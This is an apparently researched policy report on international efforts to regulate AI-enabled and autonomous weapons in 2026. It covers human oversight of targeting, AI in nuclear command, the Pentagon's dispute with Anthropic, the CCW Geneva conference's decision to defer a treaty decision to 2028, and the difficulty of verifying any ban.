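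This also affects who can fairly be blamed. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw simulated drone flights using software that removed the least suitable options before they chose. According to the paper's discussion, if software left only one suitable and one unsuitable option, oversight would become ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the overseer morally responsible. The study did not involve weapons, but a targeting officer who can only approve or reject is in a similar position.

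Commanders help decide which names reach the reviewing officer. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each of Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If a commander lowers the minimum score for listing someone from 90 to 70, many more people become targets before any officer reviews them. Rules that cover only the final approval would not cover the choice of that minimum.

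Some critics worry that reviewers will stop making the legal judgement at all. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may come to substitute probabilities for legal assessment, gradually weakening protection for civilians. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, traces the reliance on numbers in targeting to the Vietnam War and argues that computer models could displace the judgement that proportionality requires. A model can estimate that a strike will kill four bystanders, but someone still has to decide whether destroying the target justifies their deaths.

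The Israeli experiments give some reason to doubt that this is inevitable, since participants became warier of the software when a strike threatened more harm to bystanders. But they knew they were in an experiment, and an experiment would not capture a gradual decline over years of war.

### Nuclear weapons

Guterres told the Security Council that combining AI with nuclear command, control and communications could be "a recipe for catastrophe", Xinhua reported. That warning covers more than his demand that humans alone decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A state could leave the decision to its president and still use AI to detect an attack, estimate where missiles will land and rank possible responses.

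In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the promise covers only that decision. They did not define human control, and their statement was not a treaty or open to inspection. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

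A president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If software identifies the attack as real and recommends a response, the president can reject the advice but has almost no way to check it. A human would still give the order, as Biden and Xi promised, but would base it almost entirely on the software's output.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could disagree with the machine because he had time to think and an idea of what a real attack would look like. A definition of human control that required only a human signature on the launch order would not ensure that the person signing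 had either.

A rule against any AI in nuclear command would have a drawback, because better software might have recognised the sunlight that a Soviet warning system mistook for missiles in 1983. But nobody can properly measure how reliable such software would be in a nuclear attack, since there are no recordings of one to test it on. States would have to decide which tasks AI may perform, how much independent evidence a leader must see, and whether people may ever decide faster to keep up with a machine. They would also have to trust each other, because no government is likely to let rivals inspect its command systems.

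### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While governments argued over wording, Anthropic wrote its own limits into its contracts. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic and three other AI companies. It later asked the four companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

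Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But Anthropic's chief executive argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to run them, and that without proper oversight they can't match the judgement of trained troops. He says the Pentagon (whose secondary official name is the Department of War) declined his offer to help improve the technology. Because he objected to the weapons' reliability and not to the weapons in principle, his objection could end once the models improve. The ICRC's objection to machines that target people would still apply.

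The government answered that elected leaders and the military should decide how to use military technology. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also feared that Anthropic might withdraw its model at any time because of the company's views. Yet the government was exploring how to use Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

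Anthropic and the Pentagon could both claim to be defending human control. Anthropic wanted a person to choose each target, while the Pentagon wanted commanders to be sure their software would work when they needed it. They disagreed about permission for future use as much as about existing weapons. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any other leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

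On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it affected customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

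The courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. She described the government's evidence as "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

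On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

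Even if Anthropic wins, its limits will apply only to its own models. The Pentagon can buy from competitors and already has an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal also did not rule out the kind of AI use that worries Spoljaric, such as Claude's role in Maven during the Iran war.

The company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

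## Why the Geneva talks put off a decision until 2028

A treaty could set limits for every army whose government joined it, unlike one company's contract terms. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW had the chance to start negotiating one. Instead, early on Saturday 21 November, they gave their experts two more years to write a text and left open whether it would be legally binding. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and any one party can block a decision in the CCW.

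### One state can say no

The 1980 convention is a framework, with detailed rules in five protocols, each covering a kind of weapon or what it leaves behind. States choose which protocols to join. By May 2026, 111 had joined the one on blinding lasers, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The newest protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003. The Guardian apparently did not count it when it reported that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, a line that Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats.

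The parties meet every year, and every five years they hold a review conference to examine how the convention is working and decide what to do next. They decide by consensus, meaning that no state objects. A government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent, or accept it and put its own interpretation on record. In September, for example, Turkey's delegate agreed to join the consensus on the experts' report only on a "clear understanding" about one part of it, according to a machine transcript from the UN.

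Consensus is hard to reach among so many governments. If each of the 128 parties had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, and decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28 per cent. Agreement is more common than that because governments influence one another and most dislike being the only one to refuse. But a government already used to being isolated is less affected by this pressure.

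Unlike many other international bodies, the CCW does not let states settle a procedural dispute by majority vote, as Løvold explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). His newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement".

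The talks require consensus because countries with large arsenals are more willing to discuss limits on their weapons if nobody can outvote them, and rules that those countries accept are more useful. But the requirement also lets any state stay in the talks and prevent them from producing anything.

### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The review conference at the end of 2016 replaced these meetings with the group of governmental experts, which agreed on its eleven guiding principles in 2019.

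The group can do only what its mandate allows. At the 2021 review conference, states told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2023 they gave it the slightly more specific task to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts could write these elements, such as a description of the weapons and a list of safeguards, without deciding whether the finished instrument would be a treaty.

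This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva. States wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible, and a Dutch ambassador chaired the group. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was ready for negotiations, but they did not persuade the others, and the experts continued their work. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that the annual meeting of the parties that year lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

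By the experts' last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, more than 70 states considered the elements a basis for negotiations. But Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that on the final day diplomats still doubted the group would agree on anything, because of American and Russian opposition. The group adopted its report that night, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced it as "positive news from Geneva" in a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

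According to 日本時事新聞, the report's description of an autonomous weapon excludes any weapon for which the people planning and carrying out an attack choose the specific target and time. It would not cover a drone that follows a truck its operator has picked. For weapons it does cover, states should set appropriate limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias.

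The ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on any specific prohibitions or restrictions and had merely confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support and appeared in an earlier draft of the report, but was left out of the final version. Human Rights Watch was more positive in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), saying that the report understated the progress made in the talks but gave states enough to start negotiating.

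### Competing plans for 2027

The experts' mandate ended with that report, so the review conference had to decide what to do next. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. They proposed three sessions in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the conference, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) describes Schialer's draft. The United States circulated its own plan in a paper dated 4 November, arguing that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that a non-binding text would be easier to revise and would not have to wait for ratification.

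| Plan | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

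Schialer had already proposed 2028, but as the deadline for a finished draft treaty. The year therefore did not come from the treaty's opponents.

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, which had supported the Assembly's 2023 resolution on these weapons, voted against, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained. The committee could only urge the parties to act, and two of the five opponents had already made clear in Geneva that they preferred voluntary guidelines or further discussion.

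### A conference without an agenda

The trouble began before the conference, when the states that had joined the protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war held their annual meetings on 12 and 13 November. Russia would not accept either meeting's agenda unless the other states restricted when observers could speak, and both meetings ended without an agreed agenda.

Russia's main target was the European Union. All 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and can speak for themselves, but the EU as an organisation has taken part as an observer since 1995. In recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. A Russian delegate complained that the EU had abused its status "to politicise the discussion". Russia wanted all observers to speak in one block at the end of the day, in what it called a non-politicised manner. Under its proposal, the whole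 block would have to stop if any state complained of a breach.

Under those terms, a landmine charity could have lost its chance to speak because an EU delegate mentioned a missile strike on Kyiv. Ireland called the proposal "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany objected that it would take power from the conference president. Britain said moving observers to the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States also objected, although, like Russia, it opposed a treaty.

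When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda there too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had made the same demand at two meetings on other weapons, so it was probably not just trying to stop a treaty on autonomous weapons. The dispute still took time from a conference that had only five days.

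The delegations got round the veto by meeting informally behind closed doors. An informal session needs no agreed agenda, but it has no public record. Stanciuc writes that Russia also kept observers, including the EU, out of the meeting. Russia thus failed to prevent the discussion but got much of what it wanted on who could take part.

At the talks, the United States pressed its five-year plan. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. These countries may have differed in their reasons and in how firmly they resisted. Japan, for example, had told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part.

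Pakistan put the case for a treaty mandate most bluntly, saying on Tuesday that the conference faced a decision "that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument, according to the headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its membership, which would have been enough for a two-thirds majority, but the conference held no vote.

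### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Schialer's draft was the starting point, and a clear majority backed it early in the week. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the text over the next day and a half.

| When | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
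|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A "draft protocol" |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then a mixture of binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
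| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An "instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what "framework protocol" meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. The term may have been an attempt to describe an agreement that one side could call a treaty and the other a set of principles.

The treaty's supporters made most of the concessions during the night. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up the presumption. For a few hours, the text closely resembled the hybrid France had wanted. By two o'clock it had also lost the word "binding", so the legal status of the result was already undecided before the final argument with Russia.

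That argument was about the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates privately suspected a tactic, because a diplomat who says their government has forbidden a concession can refuse it without defending the refusal, and the others cannot check the claim, though it may have been true. Russia did not change its position, and the others removed both terms.

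Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m., according to the NPR report that Stanciuc cites. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The old mandate had finished, so without a decision at the conference the experts would have had no authority to meet in 2027.

### What the states agreed

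Under the final decision, the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". As in 2023, the decision leaves open what kind of instrument this will be.

In UN language, to "elaborate" a text is to work it out in detail, and the result can be a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. That committee was told from the start to write a convention, whereas the Geneva experts' mandate refers only to an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines. The 2021 mandate also used the word "elaborate", and no treaty followed.

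日本時事新聞 reports that, under the final document, the experts will set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how armies should carry them out. They will also examine whether states need to codify the law or develop it further. The group's chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting in November 2027. The group will submit its report to the 2028 meeting and will recommend in it a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

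The text permits either result because the states postponed the choice, but that does not make the two equally likely. The experts would have to agree by consensus to recommend a protocol, and the parties would then have to agree by consensus to adopt it. After that, each government would decide whether to join. Russia or the United States could block either consensus. Austria could block voluntary guidelines in the same way, but its threat to do so would be weaker, because governments that are content with existing law lose little if the talks produce nothing.

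The experts could also fail to agree on a recommendation and only list the options. The parties would then face much the same choice in 2028 as they did in 2026.

The conference made some progress. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts could write only elements of an instrument. Now they must write the instrument itself and address its legal status, which the earlier mandate let them avoid. The conference also formally endorsed the elements agreed in September, so opponents will find it harder to reopen questions such as which weapons the talks cover. The new mandate runs for two years instead of three.

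However, the group will meet no more often than before. It will have ten days a year, or 20 in total, compared with 25 under the seven states' plan and 30 under Schialer's. The first two sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The convention's small support unit will get one more full-time employee for the extra work.

The final document also records that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They did not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the usual purpose of a review conference, and they could not agree on the opening part of their final declaration. The document does not name the states that objected.

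### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. She conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. She had good reason to emphasize the positive, because her office supports the talks and has to work with every government in them.

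The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to start negotiating at once, and called the result a missed opportunity. It also thought the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal. But that support was already visible in the First Committee's vote three weeks earlier, and it did not change Russia's position in Geneva.

Campaigners criticised the decision more harshly. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "an empty agreement". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Before the conference, it had urged states to reject any mandate that left the result open as "a meaningless waste of resources", but the states that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate.

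Some of those states sounded more resigned than angry. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Belgium had warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with new threats, but it was among the countries that softened their positions on the last night.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is more true of Russia, which had refused to negotiate and saw the word "negotiate" removed. The United States got its ten days a year and no commitment to a treaty, but not the guarantee of a non-binding text or the five years to prepare it that it had asked for. It will have to argue about a binding protocol again in 2028, three years earlier than it wanted. Neither Løvold nor ABC News quotes an American or Russian delegate on the result.

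People who wanted no treaty, or not yet, could also welcome the decision because it kept the military powers in the talks. 日本時事新聞 sees value in continuing a process that includes the major countries. Russia and North Korea voted against the First Committee's resolution and China abstained, and the newspaper argues that a protocol without these neighbours would restrict Japan but not them. North Korea has never joined the CCW, though, so the Geneva talks cannot bring it in.

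Continuing the Geneva talks weakens the case that the treaty's supporters can make for negotiating elsewhere. If the conference had collapsed, they could have told hesitant governments that Geneva had failed. Those governments can now answer that the experts have a mandate and will report in 2028. Løvold thinks states that are serious about the problem should not wait, and the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, had urged Norway to prepare a parallel process even before the conference opened.

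## Whether a treaty would work without the main military powers

Governments that do not want to wait for the 2028 decision in Geneva can avoid the consensus rule in two main ways. The UN General Assembly can vote to open negotiations, or willing states can write a treaty on their own. Both methods have produced treaties quickly, but the United States, Russia and China usually stayed out, and the treaties changed the behavior of their members much more than that of these three countries.

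### Two routes around the veto

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. A resolution to open negotiations needs a majority of the states voting, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats it as an important question, and abstentions do not count. In 2016, 123 states voted to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which argues for moving the autonomous weapons talks out of Geneva. The United States and Russia voted against. Delegates negotiated the treaty in about four weeks of meetings in 2017, under rules that let them settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. Only the Netherlands opposed the final text, which it could have blocked alone under a consensus rule.

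Russia itself used a General Assembly vote to start the cybercrime talks in 2019, winning by 79 to 60 over American and European objections. The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three.

The independent route starts with one government inviting the others to negotiate. Canada took it after the CCW's first review conference agreed only weak limits on landmines. In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Fourteen months later, 121 states signed. Norway took the same route on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area). It announced its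 own talks on the last day of the 2006 review conference, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008.

The organisers avoided a veto by limiting full participation in the final negotiations to governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban. Other governments could only observe. Human Rights Watch notes that Norway's group also didn't put square brackets around disputed wording, a practice that in Geneva kept every weaker wording under negotiation until the last night.

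A third possibility is a new protocol to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8, under which any party can propose one in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a conference open to all states must follow. By August, 66 parties, one more than necessary, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. However, some may be less willing to overrule Russia and the United States, and the proposal would fail if two changed their minds. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents who could not prevent the conference could therefore still claim a veto over its outcome.

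### Four votes in New York

The General Assembly's First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
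| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly votes again on each text, usually in December, with slightly different totals. The 2023 resolution received 152 votes in favor and the 2024 resolution received 166, the number that Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026) cites. The United States supported both, then changed sides after Donald Trump returned to office.

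None of these resolutions opened negotiations. In 2023 the Assembly asked Guterres for a report, and in 2024 it arranged two days of informal talks in New York. Since then it has mainly urged the Geneva group to move faster, which a government can support without wanting a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, so at least 33 of the 163 had not backed one. The campaign's director says only about a dozen states oppose one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Events in Focus (2026) names six that have consistently blocked negotiations: Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States. Only three of the six voted no in October.

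A vote to leave Geneva would be harder to win, because some supporters of a treaty want the military powers to take part and others are close American allies. Britain led a joint statement in New York that called the Geneva talks the world's best chance of a result. Moyes thinks the aim was to stop states from taking the subject elsewhere. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, described a breakaway treaty as a risk if the Geneva talks produced no agreement.

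No government is known to have started a separate process in the two weeks after the Geneva conference. Neither AP nor NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) mentions one in reporting the outcome. Austria, Ireland and Mexico would be the obvious organisers, since all three belonged to the core groups behind the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties and signed the seven-state plan for talks in 2027. But Austria and Ireland also helped make the compromise on the last night in Geneva, and abandoning it within weeks would be awkward for them.

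### What earlier bans changed

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers differs from the other three because the major powers joined it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all members. Non-members include states outside the CCW, such as Iran and North Korea. The US Army cancelled a laser weapon for infantry in 1995, and blinding lasers never became a normal weapon of war. The ICRC (2026) cites the ban as proof that early regulation works.

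The ban on blinding lasers is weak evidence that a treaty would work without the major powers, because states agreed to it by consensus with those powers present. They also gave up little, since a laser that blinds people is much less useful than software that finds targets. The time for an early ban on autonomous weapons may be running out. According to AP, activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

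The landmine ban is a closer comparison. Human Rights Watch counted 33 states still outside it in 2022, including the United States, Russia and China. By then, members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the legal trade had almost ended. Most members' armies could manage without the mines, and campaigners had drawn voters' attention to the victims.

The treaty's effect on countries that have not joined is harder to judge. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and banned their export in 1992, but both changes came before the treaty, so the campaign against mines or a change in American tactics may explain more than the treaty does. In 2024 the United States approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia has laid them on a vast scale. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants worldwide had fallen below 4,000 a year by 2013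 but were above 6,000 in 2024.

The 2008 ban on cluster munitions followed a similar course. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine did not join. By 2022 members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, and nobody had reported a member using the weapon. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016 and blamed falling orders and the political climate, so the treaty probably influenced a company in a country that had not joined. But that influence didn't last once a large war began. Russia and Ukraine both fired cluster munitions after February 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from July 2023.

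All nine nuclear-armed states rejected the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and so did the allies that rely on American protection. Human Rights Watch credits the treaty with strengthening norms against the weapons, but no state has given up a warhead because of it, and several arsenals have grown since. The states that joined had no warheads to give up, and the governments that have them believe their survival may depend on keeping them.

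Autonomous weapons seem to fall between landmines and nuclear weapons. Most armies don't yet depend on them, which favours a ban, but they could soon matter more in battle than mines ever did. A treaty among willing states would probably keep its members from building drones that hunt people. It could also shrink the market, because a Turkish or Israeli manufacturer would have less reason to offer a feature that most of its customers couldn't legally buy. The treaty would do little in a war between two states that hadn't joined, such as Russia and Ukraine.

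Some absent powers may join later. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined in 2020. Voters could also push hesitant governments to join. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported international controls on AI weapons, Løvold writes. The respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and the question did not include the possibility that an enemy would refuse to sign.

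### Leaving the landmine ban

Five countries near or next to Russia have left the landmine treaty. The withdrawals of Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Latvia was therefore free to use anti-personnel mines by the time it chaired the November debate. Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

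The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended that their countries leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, together. They argued that the threat from Russia had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can cite this as a warning. A country that gives up a useful weapon while its most dangerous neighbour keeps it may abandon that commitment once the neighbour attacks someone.

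Humanitarian organisations argue instead that states write the laws of war for dangerous times, and that a rule protects nobody if governments drop it when they feel threatened. Supporters of the mine ban treaty can also point out that about 160 members stayed. The departures even suggest that the ban had worked, since Finland had destroyed more than a million mines by 2015 and had to rebuild its stockpile from almost nothing.

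Both sides have a point, but the Finnish example is less reassuring for autonomous weapons. A country that leaves the landmine ban needs factories, money and months to rebuild its stocks. One that left a ban on autonomous weapons could install the forbidden software on drones it already owned, perhaps in days, so a notice period would give its neighbours little protection.

The landmine treaty also has a clause that delays withdrawal while the departing state is at war. Ukraine could not leave for that reason, so it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. Copying the clause would make a new treaty harder to leave, but frontline states might then refuse to join.

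### The same drone with different software

A treaty would also have to deal with cheating. An inspector examining a small attack drone would find the same camera, computer and vehicle-detection software whether the drone waits for an operator to press a key before it dives or dives as soon as the software's confidence score is high enough. The difference may be one setting that a technician can change in the field.

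Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, which are rare and hard to make, but autonomous weapons have no such ingredient. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some are easy to buy or build, even for individuals and criminal groups.

The landmine ban has no permanent inspectors either. Members report on their stocks each year, and campaign groups look for violations. That works fairly well because a mine stays in the ground, where a deminer can find it and often identify its type. But investigators cannot tell from the damage after a drone strike whether a person approved the attack.

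### Records of each attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of every attack, showing who the operator was, what she saw and when she approved the strike. The army would compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would give an international body only the code, which would reveal nothing about the operation. If someone later accused the army of letting a machine choose the target, the army could open the file and prove that nobody had edited it.

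But the code can't prove that the file was accurate when it was created. The army owns the computer that writes the record, and software can generate an "approval" that looks like a person's. The army could also leave an attack out of the records. And a drone whose radio link is jammed can't send back its last pictures before it explodes, so records would often be missing for the attacks most likely to have been autonomous.

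Governments are not moving towards this remedy. According to Reaching Critical Will, some participants in the Geneva talks asked early in 2026 to restore wording that had been removed on predictability, reliability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct what a weapon did and who was responsible). The experts' final text in September included none of the three, nor explainability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

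### Technical limits

Engineers can build restrictions into the weapon. They might program a drone to stay inside a marked area, shut down after 20 minutes or arm its warhead only after an operator sends a coded signal. These limits help an army that wants to obey the treaty, since they stop a tired crew from breaking it by accident.

They are much weaker against an army that wants to cheat, because the owner of a drone can replace its software. Soldiers in Ukraine have loaded altered software onto Chinese civilian drones to remove the manufacturer's limits. A hardware lock is harder to defeat, especially for a foreign buyer or an armed group without good engineers, but the country that designs the drone can make a version without it. Jamming also blocks approval signals, so armies would want an exception for the battles in which they most want autonomy.

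### Inspections

Inspectors could visit factories and depots, copy the software from a sample of drones and test it. The sample could be fairly small. If 1 per cent of a very large stock of drones carried forbidden software, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those drones.

An inspection would show only which software a weapon had on the day of the visit. An army could keep the forbidden version on a server and install it after the inspectors left. It would also have a legitimate reason to refuse access to its code, since an enemy who knows how the software recognises tanks can paint or cover them to fool it. Visits to declared depots would miss drones that soldiers assemble in workshops near the front.

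Inspectors might learn more from things that are harder to change quickly, such as training manuals, exercises and purchase contracts. A brigade that plans to send out 500 drones with five operators probably doesn't intend to have a person approve every strike. Such a plan would justify questions but not prove a violation, because the brigade could claim that most of the drones were decoys.

### Inquiries after an incident

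States could instead appoint investigators to examine suspicious attacks. The investigators would collect wreckage, interview witnesses and ask the army for its records. If they recovered the drone's computer, it might still hold the software, which would show what the drone could do.

Outsiders still can't say whether a 2020 drone attack in Libya was autonomous, which shows how hard it can be to investigate the use of these weapons. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that the forces had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone that way. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve an attack.

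Investigators also need access to the site and the operator's records. The army under suspicion may control the site, and it still holds the records even if it loses that control. After the strike on the school in Minab, the United States investigated its own forces and kept the findings secret. A treaty could require members to hand over such files and treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion, but it could not require anything of a government that never joined.

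Cheating would also be easier to detect under some rules than others. A general duty of human control would be very difficult to check. A ban on drones that target people would be somewhat easier, because investigators could look for software that recognises human bodies. But a drone may need the same software to avoid bystanders, and a few lines of code determine whether it avoids a person or attacks them.

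## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

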